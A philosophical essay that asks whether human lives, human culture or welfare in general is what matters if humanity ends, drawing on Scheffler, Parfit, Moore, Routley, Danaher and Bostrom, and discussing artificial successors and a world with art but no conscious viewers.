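# What is worth preserving if humanity does not survive: human lives or human culture

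## Three accounts of what human extinction would destroy

Human extinction is the end of the species *Homo sapiens*, whether or not anything succeeds it. For most of Western history, hardly anyone thought it possible. In *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, Torres (2025) attributes this to the beliefs that a perfect God had made a complete chain of creatures, none of which could disappear, and that the end of the world would bring believers eternal life. Both beliefs weakened in the nineteenth century, and the ethics of extinction has become a field of study only in the past twenty years or so.

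Nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could cause human extinction, and perhaps so could superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans at nearly every mental task. AI is unusual among these threats because it might leave a successor, an artificial being or civilisation that takes humanity's place. An AI successor might write a great deal of music, for example, whether or not anyone was there to enjoy it. Whether that would make up for any of the loss depends on what extinction would destroy.

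In *The Afterlife* (2012), a set of lectures on why it matters to people that others will live on after them, Scheffler observed that the destruction of the earth would end all human joy, creativity, love, friendship, virtue and happiness. In a later book, *Why Worry about Future Generations?* (2018), he listed more everyday things: singing and dancing, close friendship, family celebrations, jokes and acts of kindness. He acknowledged in the lectures that human suffering, cruelty and injustice would end too, and thought it not immediately obvious that the losses outweigh the gains. Yet he suggested that few people would weigh the two before feeling dismay. Part of his explanation is that valuing something comes very close to wanting it to last.

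People who want singing and joking to last may care about the activities or about the people engaged in them. Singing needs singers, and a joke needs someone to get it, so as long as only humans sing and joke, nobody has to say which they care about. The question becomes practical only when some other kind of being might take over the activities.

On a *survival-focused account*, what matters most is that human beings go on living good lives. Music, humour, friendship and art matter as parts of those lives. Scheffler's position is close to this. According to Fanciullo, Scheffler wants the chain of human generations to continue in conditions where people flourish, and he denies that the goodness of future lives is the only reason to prevent extinction.

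On the *culture-focused account*, what matters most is that goods such as music, humour, friendship and art continue, whoever makes or enjoys them. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit described people who hold roughly this view, in a passage that Finneron-Burns discusses in *‘Humanity’*. They see little value in the mere sum of happiness and care instead about "ideal goods": the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just world. Parfit's list is more high-minded than Scheffler's and leaves out humour, and a culture-focused writer has to decide how much of ordinary life to include. Finneron-Burns draws the awkward conclusion that if people care about what humans can do, and a machine could do the same, they have no reason left to regret the end of *Homo sapiens*.

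On the *welfare-focused account*, it matters most that there are conscious beings with good lives, human or not. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) argue that effects on the far future are the most important feature of what people do today. For much of the argument they measure value by total welfare, an assumption they later relax. They use estimates that a civilisation spread across the Milky Way might contain about 10^36 future lives without digital minds and 10^45 with them, a billion times as many. If those digital minds were conscious and their lives went well, humans would contribute only a tiny share of the total welfare.

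Greaves, reviewing Scheffler's 2018 book, calls the broadly utilitarian approach to future generations the standard account. She describes Scheffler as placing alongside it reasons of interest, love, valuation and reciprocity, none of which rests on a duty to promote welfare. Scheffler begins from attachments that people already have, while a welfare-focused writer asks how good the future would be for whoever is in it.

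### Kinds of value, and beings that count

A lullaby that gets a baby to sleep has instrumental value, or value as a means to something else. A thing has final value if it is valuable for its own sake, so anyone who thinks a lullaby is worth having even when it puts nobody to sleep thinks it has final value. Music can also matter as part of something else that has final value. An evening of singing with friends is part of a good life, whereas a vaccine only helps to make one possible. Music matters in this way on the survival-focused account, so defenders of that account can agree with culture-focused writers that music is more than useful. They disagree about whether music would still be important if it were no longer part of any human life.

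Some things are good for someone, as a friendship is good for the two friends. Other things may be good without benefiting anyone. Someone who thinks the universe is better for containing a string quartet that nobody will ever hear believes in this second kind of value, and a culture-focused writer who wants art to continue without an audience has to defend it.

Consciousness means having experiences. A person listening to a recorded quartet experiences the music, but the loudspeaker playing it presumably experiences nothing. A moral patient is a being whose interests count morally in their own right. Breaking a promise to a friend can wrong the friend, but breaking a violin wrongs at most its owner, because a violin is not a moral patient. Greaves and MacAskill think AI might be conscious, since leading theories in the philosophy of mind do not tie consciousness to biology, and they find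 it plausible that conscious AI would have a moral status at least comparable to that of humans.

The philosopher Johann Frick has applied the idea of final value to humanity as a whole. He points out that cherishing or protecting a thing does not commit anyone to wanting more instances of it. Finneron-Burns agrees that one can want to preserve the Great Sphinx of Giza without wanting a second one. But humans die, so she thinks humanity is more like a forest, which nobody can preserve without planting new trees. Even on this comparison, Frick's position differs from the pursuit of maximum total welfare, because he can want enough new people for humanity to continue and flourish without wanting as many as the galaxy will hold.

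Like other philosophers, Frick does not fit neatly into one of the three accounts. He wants humanity to survive, but he finds it special for capacities such as language, rational thought, responsiveness to moral reasons and making art, all of which another kind of being might one day have. As Fanciullo notes, Frick also concedes that the case for humanity's survival can be overridden if future lives would be very bad, which is a concern about welfare.

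### Going extinct and being extinct

"Survival" can mean that the people now alive do not die, or that the species continues. Either can happen without the other. Everyone alive today will be dead in little more than a century, even if humanity thrives, and if everyone freely decided against having children, the species would end without anyone being killed. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen says the key difference between ordinary mortality and extinction is that others ordinarily outlive the dead, and asks why that matters. Some philosophers answer that it allows many more flourishing lives, and others that humanity is an existing thing of value that deserves to be conserved as such. The survival-focused account concerns the species, though anyone who holds it presumably cares about the deaths too.

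*Unfinished Business* develops a further answer, first proposed by the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, that important business would remain undone if humanity died out soon. This idea does not belong to any one of the three accounts. A culture-focused writer might be content for an AI successor to complete, say, a scientific theory of the universe, but a survival-focused writer might reply that the work was humanity's to finish.

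Torres separates Going Extinct, the process, from Being Extinct, the state that follows, and illustrates the difference with two people who agree that a pandemic that wiped out humanity would be bad. One means only that it would cause horrific suffering and cut short some eight billion lives. The other also means the loss of everyone who would have lived later. The astronomer Carl Sagan estimated that 500 trillion more people would live if humanity lasted another ten million years. The first person thinks their absence would be no loss, because never existing harms nobody.

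In other work Torres sorts the possible views into three families:

- *Equivalence views*: the badness of extinction is just the badness of going extinct. If the process involved no suffering and no early deaths, there would be nothing bad about the outcome.
- *Further-loss views*: being extinct is bad too, over and above anything that happens on the way there.
- *Pro-extinctionist views*: being extinct would be better than continuing to exist. Most who think so still regard killing people as wrong.

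Parfit's best-known argument belongs with the further-loss views. He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the greater difference is between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far greater, because only the second prevents all the people who might have come later from existing. On an equivalence view, the second war is worse only because it kills more people, and each of those additional deaths is as bad as any other.

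Torres's families of views concern when extinction is bad and leave open what is bad about it. A culture-focused writer will count a loss beyond the deaths in any extinction that permanently ends music. Survival-focused writers can count a further loss even if a thriving successor takes over. For welfare-focused writers, it depends on whether creating more good lives matters. Anyone who wants the greatest total welfare will think the missing future people a vast loss. But the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Greaves and MacAskill's paper acknowledges that a lack of future lives would not be such a loss on a person-affecting approach, which holds that making lives good matters but making more good lives does not.

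Torres applies the label "pro-extinctionist" to pessimists, who think life is not worth living, to radical environmentalists, who want to save the biosphere from humans, and to people in the technology industry who would like posthuman or digital beings to replace the species. Many in the last group would be surprised by the label, since they campaign against human extinction and disagree with Torres partly about what "human" means.

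### Who counts as humanity

The ordinary definition of humanity is biological. Humanity is the species *Homo sapiens*, and it is extinct when its last member dies. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who did much to establish the study of catastrophic risk, instead defines humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life". He sees no reason to think that the biological idea of a species matches what people have reason to value, and he writes that it need not be a catastrophe if humans changed themselves so much that they no longer belonged to the species. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) uses the same phrase in *Extinction of the human species*, counting a risk as existential if it could bring "Earth-originating intelligent life" to an early end or permanently ruin most of what that life might have become.

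In a footnote, Greaves and MacAskill define "human" as *Homo sapiens* and any descendants of at least comparable moral status, "even if they are non-biological". Wilkinson, in *How to neglect the long term*, lets the reader take "people" to mean only humans or a much larger class of moral patients. Finneron-Burns defines humanity more narrowly, as human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing, so neither machines nor a species that merely survived would count as humanity.

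These definitions give different verdicts on the same event. Suppose that a superintelligence kills everyone and continues to exist, but has no experiences. Humanity is then biologically extinct. It is also extinct on Greaves and MacAskill's definition, at least if a machine that feels nothing lacks the moral status they require. On the bare wording of Bostrom's definition, humanity has survived, because intelligent life that began on Earth still exists. Bostrom would still regard this outcome as bad, because he is concerned with existential catastrophe, an event that permanently destroys most of the value the future could have had. He counts even some futures that contain humans as existential catastrophes. Now suppose instead that the successor is conscious, descends from humanity in the relevant sense and has a very good life. Every human being is dead in this case too, but humanity has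 survived on both of the broader definitions.

Two people can both oppose "human extinction" even if one wants the species to last and the other is indifferent to its fate or wants something better to replace it. Torres calls the statement "I oppose human extinction" meaningless until the speaker defines the term and says which aspect of extinction is bad. That is too strong, because almost everyone who makes the statement is at least against the killing of eight billion people. But it does leave open what should come afterwards. In the comments under Daily Nous' *What Do Philosophers Think About Human Extinction?*, Torres distinguishes *terminal* extinction, in which the population falls to zero for ever and leaves no successors, from *phyletic* extinction, in which *Homo sapiens* turns into another species.

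### Six futures

Humans, consciousness and culture now exist together, and ordinary life gives nobody a reason to choose between them. The table lists six imagined or proposed futures in which one or more of them is missing. At least one of these futures has a serious advocate in the philosopher Derek Shiller, whom Finneron-Burns quotes. He argues that humans should engineer their own extinction to free resources for artificial beings with better lives. The consciousness column excludes animals, and "culture" means music, humour, friendship and art.

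| Future | Do humans remain? | Does consciousness remain? | Does culture remain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A last human generation with nothing after it | Only until that generation dies | Only until that generation dies | Only until that generation dies |
| Art and machines remain but nobody is conscious | No | No | Artworks do, and machines may add to them, but nobody enjoys them |
| Humans survive but lose reason, art or purpose | Yes | Yes | Little or none |
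| Conscious workers with no time for music, jokes or friends | No, or only at the margins | Yes | No |
| A superintelligence with aims unrelated to ours | No | Unknown | Probably not |
| Artificial people with better lives take our place | No | Yes | Yes, perhaps in unfamiliar forms |

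## A last human generation with nothing after it

In the simplest of the six futures, people stop having children and nothing replaces humanity. Nobody dies early, and the last generation has its music, jokes and friends until the end. If this future is bad, it must be either because of what those people go through or because nobody comes after them.

Scheffler first asked his audience to imagine living a normal lifespan knowing that an asteroid would destroy the earth thirty days after their own death. He thought few people would be indifferent just because they would not be there to see it, which suggests that they care about more than their own experiences. But the asteroid would also kill everyone they love, which is enough to explain their horror. So he turned to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men* (1992), in which humans have become infertile and nobody has been born for more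 than twenty-five years. Infertility shortens no one's life, but James imagined a world of listlessness and depression, where suicide has increased and the British government opens pornography shops to maintain interest in sex in case the infertility proves temporary. Scheffler found the core of this believable. He predicted that people in an infertile world would lose confidence in the value of many activities, see less reason to engage in them and stop caring about them.

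Everyone now alive will die, and world leaders do not treat this as a crisis. For the people now living, the infertile world differs only in that no new people will be born. If they would find that a catastrophe, Scheffler argued, then in one respect the existence of strangers who have not yet been born matters more to them than their own survival. A more selfish explanation is that the youngest would have nobody to look after them in old age. Scheffler accepted that this would be part of the trouble, but he did not believe that well-programmed caregiver robots would restore everyone's calm. He also did not think the despair would come only from disappointed expectations, because he suspected that people who grew up knowing they were the last would lack confidence in their activities from the start.

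This is all conjecture, as Scheffler acknowledged, and a novelist's dystopia is weak evidence of how real people would behave. His prediction is easier to judge one pursuit at a time.

### Which pursuits would lose their point

Scheffler thought a pursuit would be vulnerable if its goal might take decades to reach, or if most of its value lay in benefiting large numbers of people over a long period. Cancer research is the clearest case because it has both features. Much political activism, building and environmental protection has at least one. Cancer researchers carry on cheerfully today even if they expect to die before anyone finds a cure, so a last generation would see the work as pointless because there would be no later patients, not merely because they could not reach the goal themselves.

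Scholarship is harder to judge. Scheffler imagined a historian who no longer sees the value of his planned research on Bulgarian military history, and a political philosopher who feels the same about writing more articles on John Rawls. They may be mistaken, and the work as worthwhile as ever, or they may have discovered that its worth always depended on a place in an ongoing human history. Scheffler saw some appeal in both answers. The answer probably depends a lot on what the research was for. If the historian hoped to add to knowledge that others would correct and extend, his work has lost much of its point, but he can still find out why a battle went as it did if that was what he wanted to understand.

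Scheffler also listed things that would keep their importance. Relief from severe pain would matter as much as it does now. Friendship would probably still matter a good deal, and might matter more, although friends usually have interests outside the friendship that could fade. Putting a hotel on a Monopoly square matters only within the game, so the end of humanity cannot make it less important. He was less sure that people would still enjoy games, because part of the pleasure is a rest from things that really matter, and few such things might remain in an infertile world.

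James's narrator, an Oxford don, tries to enjoy music, books and wine but rarely can, even though listening to music, like playing a game, needs no future audience. Scheffler tentatively suggested that people see such pleasures as parts of a good life, and may see a life as part of a chain of generations, so that ending the chain would change what the pleasures mean. He expected people to differ. His suggestion is the least convincing part of his prediction, because grief could stop a last generation from enjoying music without making the music any less worth hearing.

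Scheffler distinguished what people would feel from whether they would be right to feel it. Suppose someone offered the last generation a drug that would make them believe humanity would continue. Before taking it, they would not expect the drug to make cancer research worthwhile again. This suggests that people think the value of some activities depends on whether others will really come after them, not just on believing that they will. Scheffler conceded that people could be wrong about this.

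Scheffler's account of valuing helps to explain why the end of music could distress people who still enjoy it. To value a choir is to believe that it is valuable, to be emotionally affected by how it fares and to see reasons to act on its behalf. Someone with these attitudes will normally want the choir to continue. People form traditions partly because a tradition can protect what they value beyond their own lifetimes. Scheffler allowed that someone might value a thing without minding whether it lasts beyond the moment, but he thought such cases very special. A joke seems to be one, since few people want to hear the same joke for ever, although they may very much want joking to go on. A last generation could therefore enjoy a wholly successful evening of music and still mourn the end of music.

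In a review for Boston Review, the philosopher Mark Johnston objected that Scheffler had turned life into a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays earlier investors with the money of later ones. If a generation's lives have value only when valuable lives follow, the last generation's lives have none. Then the lives of the generation before it have none either, and so on back to the present. Since humanity will end some day, nobody's life would have any value. But this regress works only if the value of each generation's lives depends almost entirely on the next generation. If friendship and an evening's music keep most of their worth when no one will come after, the last generation can still live good lives, and the regress doesn't start.

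It is still unclear why the date of the end should matter so much. In the film *Annie Hall*, the young Alvy Singer refuses to do his homework because the universe is expanding and will break apart. The scene is funny because the end is billions of years away, but Scheffler had no argument that Alvy was wrong to care. He could only speculate that people do not know how to fit such long periods into their thinking about what matters.

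### Unfinished work and wasted sacrifices

Scheffler mostly gives reasons to keep valued things going, and a culture that never changed again could satisfy them. Jonathan Knutzen points this out in *Unfinished Business* and looks instead to projects whose goals humanity has not yet reached. He distinguishes *perpetuation-value*, the value of keeping something going, from *progress-value*, the value of completing something or bringing it closer to completion. Science has progress-value because it aims at a systematic understanding of nature. He assumes that art has no such goal, and mentions Picasso's reported remark, on leaving the painted cave at Lascaux, that artists had learned nothing in twelve thousand years.

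Friendship and humour presumably have no goal to complete either. Knutzen's argument therefore gives a last generation a reason to regret leaving physics unfinished, but not to regret losing most of what a culture-focused writer wants to keep. He also does not count progress towards justice, which was on Parfit's list of ideal goods. Anyone who exists deserves fair treatment, but in Knutzen's view that is no reason for more people to exist.

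Knutzen thinks that a unified theory of the physical forces would be a meaningful achievement even if further scientific progress left everyone's welfare unchanged. He supposes this to test whether finishing science is good only because the discoveries will make people better off. Earlier scientists would share in the achievement, like members of a relay team who ran their legs but died before the team won.

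Knutzen also raises a problem for his own view. People could form a chain of lights across the earth that made a beautiful pattern from space, but they would have no reason to bother if nobody was ever going to see it. He asks why the long pattern of scientific progress is any different. He answers that scientists aim at something worth having, and that taking part can give meaning to their lives. This explains why they would be disappointed to stop, but it is less clear that it gives humanity a reason to continue once they are dead. Masny (2025) argues in *Meaningful Lives and Meaningful Futures* that if a meaningful history is like a meaningful life, the reasons it provides for preventing extinction differ substantially from Knutzen's. Knutzen accepts that a humanity that had finished all its important projects would lose nothing of this kind by ending, and he offers his argument as one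 part of an explanation.

Patrick Kaczmarek and SJ Beard appeal to the past instead. In *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* (2019), they argue that even a unanimous decision to end humanity would wrong the people who gave up life, limb or livelihood for posterity. In their main example, a man called Michael gives part of his liver to a sick stranger, Jeff, which shortens Michael's life by ten years. Jeff then drinks heavily and dies four months later. Most people will feel that Jeff has wronged Michael. Kaczmarek and Beard hold that if someone goes beyond the call of duty, at great sacrifice, and reasonably judges that this will allow another person to achieve a greater good, the other person wrongs the giver by failing to promote that good. By ending humanity, the last generation would be treating its ancestors a little as Jeff treated Michael.

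Elizabeth Finneron-Burns criticised this argument in *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness* (2021). She finds it unclear what it means to realise the benefits of a sacrifice, and how much of the benefit people must realise for the sacrifice to be worthwhile. She also denies that the living betray their ancestors' trust, because trust requires an agreement and the living never made one with their ancestors. If someone gives the neighbours a million dollars in the hope that they will set up a college fund for their children, and they spend it on a new kitchen, she thinks they have betrayed nobody. Her other main objection is that the argument depends on *existential benefits*, the supposed benefits of being brought into existence with a good life. Many of the philosophers whom Kaczmarek and Beard want to persuade are sceptical that such benefits exist.

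Kaczmarek and Beard, in *Do We Owe the Past a Future?*, reply that the neighbours do betray a trust, though they may be justified in doing so. By trust they mean an expectation that the beneficiary will respond to moral reasons, which needs no prior agreement. They treat worthwhileness as a matter of degree, so they need no line between worthwhile sacrifices and others. On existential benefits, they observe that most people think a miserable life can be bad for the person living it, and that it would be odd to deny that a good life can be good for someone. Many people are also grateful to Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who helped to avert a nuclear war during a false alarm, even if they would never have been born had the war happened. Kaczmarek and Beard claim that failing to create possible people can make an ancestor's sacrifice less worthwhile, not that anyone owes it to those possible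 people to create them.

The reply deals fairly well with the charge of begging the question, but it does less to show that a last generation would be acting wrongly. Kaczmarek and Beard themselves say that nobody can oblige another person to accept a greater sacrifice than the original one, and that duties to the past should broadly fit people's long-term interests and their idea of a good life. Raising children one does not want is a heavy burden that fits neither. Jeff wasted nearly everything he had received, while a last generation would already have enjoyed centuries of benefit from earlier sacrifices. Many people who sacrificed for posterity were presumably thinking of a few generations of free or well-fed descendants, and it is hard to know whether they would have minded an end thousands of years later. Knutzen, who wants to find unfinished business in science, is himself sceptical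 of such appeals to the past.

### An end that wrongs nobody

In *What's wrong with human extinction?*, Finneron-Burns (2017) considered four possible objections to extinction: that it would prevent millions of births, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and traumatise them. She assessed these using contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. People who will never exist cannot reject anything, and a civilisation has no standpoint of its own. She therefore accepted only the pain, deaths and trauma of existing people as reasons against extinction.

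On this view, a freely chosen and painless end might be permissible, as it would be on what Torres calls an equivalence view. But Scheffler's prediction matters because it concerns psychological harm. If life in a childless world would be as bleak as James imagined, people forced into it could reasonably object for their own sake. They would have less reason to object if everyone had freely chosen it. However, everyone is unlikely to agree, and those who disagreed could keep having children unless somebody stopped them.

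Scheffler's appeal to the attachments of living people fits this approach because it gives no rights to people who may never exist. The New Statesman (2020) presented it as a way to avoid that difficulty. But it makes the case for survival depend heavily on what living people happen to care about.

James Lenman had made a similar distinction in *On Becoming Extinct* (2002). As Scheffler summarises the paper, Lenman argued that since humans will die out some day, it makes no difference whether this happens sooner or later from an impersonal point of view, which gives no special weight to anybody's own attachments. Lenman did not think extinction desirable, and he thought there were good "generation-centred" reasons to prefer a later end, although other considerations can override them. On this view, a parent may have excellent reasons for wanting the species to outlast their children, even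 if an impartial observer would be indifferent.

Welfare-focused writers who want more good lives will reject Lenman's first claim, because a later end leaves time for more of them. Those who, like Frick, give humanity final value may also prefer to conserve it for longer. Knutzen's argument supports a narrower reply. If understanding nature is worth achieving, it is better for humanity to end after achieving it than just before, but further delay adds nothing of that kind.

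In *A good exit*, Handfield agrees with Lenman that the main reasons for delaying extinction are partial, arising from the attachments and projects of the final few generations. He accepts that there may also be impartial reasons, but expects these ultimately to favour hastening extinction. Later generations could then face a painful conflict between their own attachments, which would favour going on, and impartial reasons to stop.

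### Would artificial heirs be enough?

A last human generation could still have successors if it built them. In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, Danaher argues that such beings could provide the future that Scheffler says people need. If the prospect of successors makes present lives more meaningful, people have reason to favour projects that make successors more likely. Artificial offspring could survive diseases and long space journeys that would kill humans, so Danaher concludes that there is reason to create them, though he does not claim that this reason outweighs every other. Unlike Shiller, he does not want humanity to make way for them.

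To reach this conclusion, Danaher changes Scheffler's premise, replacing the survival of humans with the survival of "human-like beings" who share roughly the same ways of thinking and valuing. He argues that the infertility case supports the change, because people in it mourn the absence of strangers who would not have been their close relatives. He infers that similar lives matter and shared genes do not. The case does not establish this, since all the missing strangers would have been human. People who do not need to be parents themselves may still need the next generation to be human.

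Danaher then repeats the asteroid case with a next generation made up entirely of artificial beings with hopes like ours, whom a catastrophe will wipe out thirty days after your death. He expects readers to feel as much despair as before. Perhaps they would, but these beings would be the only heirs left, and people can be distraught at losing a second-best. A better test would be to tell the people of James's infertile world that artificial heirs were coming, and see how much their despair eased.

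In a footnote, Scheffler imagined a new species of nonhuman persons suddenly emerging as humans disappeared. He thought they might offer some consolation, depending largely on what they were like and how their history related to ours. He doubted they would seem as good as human successors, partly because they would not give people what he called a personalised relation to the future. With human successors, he wrote, the future is more like a party one had to leave early than a gathering of strangers.

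That doubt has less force against Danaher's proposal than against a species that appears from nowhere, because artificial offspring might grow up among humans, know them by name and remember them afterwards. But Scheffler also believed that people want humanity to survive even though its values will change in ways they cannot foresee and would not always welcome. If he is right, people want more from their heirs than shared values. Grandparents, for example, do not usually wish for different grandchildren when the ones they have do not share their tastes.

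Whether artificial heirs could replace human ones also depends on the pursuit. They could continue physics and read the history of the Bulgarian army. But if they were protected from disease, as Danaher proposes, a cancer researcher's work would not benefit them. Danaher replies to such worries that the pursuit of knowledge, the creation of art and the relief of suffering do not much depend on having a biological body. That may be true of those projects, but Scheffler's list also included dancing and family celebrations, and it is unclear what a birthday party would mean to someone who was created as an adult and did not age.

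Danaher's argument may also require the heirs to be conscious, and he at least grants that sentience is probably valuable in them. He says nobody can be certain that other humans are conscious either, and that people infer it from behaviour. He thinks that if artificial offspring behaved as though they had experiences, their consciousness should cause no more worry than that of future humans. But a human child has a brain like its parents', which is evidence of consciousness that we would not have for a machine. The drug in Scheffler's example would also make the last generation completely confident that others were coming. If people would still want real successors, convincing behaviour would not be enough for them either.

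## Art and machines remain but nobody is conscious

The last generation would leave its museums, libraries and recordings behind, whether or not it also built successors. In one imagined case, a gallery's roof holds and its solar panels keep the air dry, so the paintings hang undamaged for ten thousand years after the last visitor dies. The end of humanity has done the gallery no harm if what matters is that the paintings exist, but nearly everything is lost if what matters is that people enjoy them.

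The two Voyager probes, which NASA launched in 1977, carry a small collection of human culture that people can no longer visit or damage. Each has a gold-plated record with greetings in 55 languages, more than a hundred pictures, sounds including human laughter, and about ninety minutes of music, including part of Beethoven's Fifth Symphony and Chuck Berry's "Johnny B. Goode". In November 2026 Voyager 1 reached one light-day from Earth, so a radio signal now takes 24 hours to get there. Its team marked the occasion while dealing with a communications fault, as Gohd (2026) reported in *Voyager 1 team, unbowed by communications glitch, celebrates epic 1-light-day distance milestone*. NASA expects the probe to keep working until at least 2027, according to Howell (2026) in *What's next for NASA interstellar Voyager 1 probe after passing 1 light-day*. Its record needs no power and will keep travelling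 long after the transmitter fails.

The people who made the Voyager Golden Record packed a cartridge and needle with it and engraved the cover with instructions for playing it, so they were hoping, however faintly, for a listener. Their decision to send it therefore doesn't show that they thought culture worth preserving without an audience. To test whether unseen art matters, one has to rule out even the possibility that somebody will find it.

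### Two worlds that nobody will ever see

G. E. Moore (1903) described such a case in *Hedonism*, a chapter of his *Principia Ethica*, to answer his former teacher Henry Sidgwick. Sidgwick had written that nobody would think it rational to produce beauty in nature that no human could ever contemplate. He knew that an artist may work without a thought for who will see the result, and that a scholar may care more about the growth of knowledge than about who has it. But he believed that when people reflect calmly, they can justify valuing such things only by pointing to the happiness of sentient beings. He added that people generally admire art and learning roughly in proportion to the pleasure they produce, though he admitted that this second argument was not conclusive, because some cultivated people treat art and knowledge as ends in themselves.

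Moore asked his readers to compare two worlds. One is as beautiful as they can imagine, with mountains, rivers, sunsets and stars in perfect proportion. The other is a heap of filth. No human being has ever lived in either world or ever could, so nobody will enjoy the first or be disgusted by the second. Moore still thought it better for the beautiful world to exist. If nothing better than beauty were attainable, he thought, people would even have a duty to make the world more beautiful. He conceded that any real choice would affect conscious beings, and that some of these effects would matter more than mere beauty.

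One weakness of the comparison is that readers have to picture the two worlds to judge them, and picturing a sunset is already a way of contemplating it. Moore told them to leave out every observer, but they still observe both worlds in imagination, enjoying one and recoiling from the other. The heap of filth makes this worse, because Moore described it as whatever disgusts us most. So a preference for the beautiful world may come from imagining visiting it.

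Moore soon made less of the example. Later in the same book, in the chapter *The Ideal*, he agreed with Sidgwick that unseen beauty has negligible value compared with the consciousness of beauty. He also defined the beautiful as that which it is good in itself to contemplate with admiration. On this definition, calling the paintings in the empty gallery beautiful means only that they would be worth looking at. In his *Ethics* (1912) he wrote that nothing seems to have final value unless it contains some feeling and some other form of consciousness as well. Lamb (2018) records in *The Last Man* that by 1942 Moore held, without qualification, that no state of affairs can be good unless somebody is having an experience.

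### Why removing the viewer costs so much

Moore could concede most of this to Sidgwick and still reject Sidgwick's conclusion that only pleasure has final value. He did so with the idea of an *organic unity*, a whole whose value differs from the sum of the values of its parts. His example in *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the opening chapter of *Principia Ethica*, was a person's consciousness of a beautiful object. The whole has great value, even though the object has little value if nobody is conscious of it and consciousness alone does not always have much value, since people are conscious of many dull things.

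Suppose that a painting nobody sees is worth 1, and that bare awareness, like that of someone staring at a blank wall, is also worth 1. Simple addition would make a person enjoying the painting worth 2, but on Moore's principle it could be worth 10. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* writes the total value as a + b + c, where a and b are the values of the parts on their own and c is the value of the whole as a whole. In this example, that gives 1 + 1 + 8 = 10.

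If the viewer dies, the total value falls from 10 to 1, even though the viewer's awareness was worth only 1 by itself. It also falls to 1 if the viewer lives but the painting burns. So someone can believe that the empty gallery has lost nearly all its value without believing that paintings were only a means to pleasant feelings.

Moore insisted that a part has the same value inside a whole as outside it, so the painting is worth 1 whether or not anyone is looking, and the extra 8 belongs to the whole. Another version of the principle allows a part's value to change, so the painting itself is worth 9 while somebody enjoys it, and the total is the same. A culture-focused writer may prefer the second version because it allows most of the value to be in the artwork, even though the artwork has that value only while it has an audience.

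Whether unseen beauty is worth a little or nothing matters a great deal. On the invented numbers, eleven unseen paintings outweigh one that somebody enjoys, so a machine that produced unseen masterpieces by the trillion could make up for the loss of every human audience there has ever been. This is true even if each painting's value is negligible, because negligible amounts add up if there are enough of them. Moore could reply that a trillion unseen paintings are themselves a whole, which need not be worth the sum of its parts, but he would have to explain why the two differ in this case. His later view avoids the difficulty because it gives unseen paintings no value, however many there are.

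In 1903 Moore still defended unseen beauty, but he did not count it among the best things. He wrote in *The Ideal* that the pleasures of human company and the enjoyment of beautiful objects are by far the most valuable things people know of. These cover much of what a culture-focused writer wants to preserve, but both are states of consciousness, so neither would exist in an empty gallery.

### The last man in the museum

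Seventy years after Moore's two worlds, the Australasian philosopher Richard Routley described the last man alive, who destroys every animal and plant he can, painlessly if you like. According to Lamb, Routley wanted a counterexample to a principle he found at the heart of Western ethics, that people may do as they wish provided they do not harm others or irreparably harm themselves. The last man harms no other person, yet Routley thought he was acting wrongly. Lamb points out that Routley did not conclude in 1973 that living things have final value. Anyone who agrees with Routley about the last man has reason to reject the principle, but the example does not establish what should replace it.

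Routley's colleague Stanley Benn soon applied the idea to art. He supposed that all humans were certain to die next Christmas Day, and claimed that anyone who cared about art would also regret it if some outstanding works were destroyed at the same time. Lamb doubts that many people share this reaction. But The Conversation's *The moral value of wilderness* argues that if the last people destroyed the art in all the world's great museums, we would call them vandals, whether or not anyone would be left to appreciate it.

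We probably would call them vandals, but the word describes their behavior, and people can behave badly without making the world worse. Smashing a Vermeer for fun shows contempt for the painter and for everyone who looked after the painting. Routley saw a similar problem with his own example, since the last man seems to be killing for the sake of it. So he added a case in which the last people clear forests and empty the seas for decent reasons, such as keeping everyone busy so they worry less about the end. He thought they still behaved badly. It is much harder to condemn people who destroy art for decent reasons. If the last people burned the pictures to keep warm in their final winter, most of us would find it sad and forgive them.

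A better test leaves out the vandal. Suppose the last person alive learns that a river will flood the gallery a year after her death, and that she could prevent this by spending her remaining weeks building a wall. If the paintings have final value without viewers, she has a reason to build it that has nothing to do with respect or bad character. Some people will think she has such a reason, but I suspect far fewer than would condemn the vandals. This suggests that much of the reaction to the vandals is about their behaviour.

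Reactions to dying forests do not transfer easily to paintings. The Ethics Centre's *Thought Experiment* (2021) describes a case by the philosopher Mary Anne Warren, in which one virus wipes out all human and animal life and another wipes out plants as well. Warren thought the second would be worse. It is harder to care about a third virus that kills nothing more but also dissolves oil paint. Plants are alive and, unlike paintings, might eventually give rise to conscious animals again.

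Don Mannison, another philosopher of the time, asked what anyone could say to a person who did not share the reaction to the last man. He added that a survey of how most people respond would not settle which response is right. His complaint also applies to Moore's two worlds. These examples can help people see what they already believe, but they do little to persuade anyone who believes something else.

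### A society with nobody in it

A writer who values culture could object that a sealed gallery leaves out what they want to preserve. People who want music to continue usually want new music, players who learn from one another, and tastes that change. A fair test of the account would therefore imagine a culture that stays active.

Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, described how competition might produce an active society without any conscious members. His "mindless outsourcers" scenario begins with uploading, a hypothetical technology that would scan a brain in fine detail and run a working copy of it on a computer. The uploads make many copies of themselves and compete for work. Once individual mental abilities can be separated and connected to other uploads, an upload that seldom does arithmetic finds it cheaper to rent the ability than to keep it. Next it rents its command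 of language, and eventually it lets a specialised module make the decisions about its personal life. Uploads that do this outcompete those that insist on doing things for themselves. In the end, nothing resembling a complete human mind may be able to compete in the economy.

Bostrom supported his judgement of this world with examples of things larger and smaller than a mind. A company is more complex than any of its employees, but people generally assume that it feels nothing, and they close it without remorse when it no longer does anyone any good. They also see nothing wrong with deleting code or removing a part of the brain that is causing seizures. A civilisation could consist entirely of such things and be richer and cleverer than ours, yet contain no one whose welfare counts. Bostrom called this, in a sense, an uninhabited society. His complaint was that its machines were not conscious,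 since it seemed to him to make no fundamental moral difference whether a mind runs on neurons or silicon.

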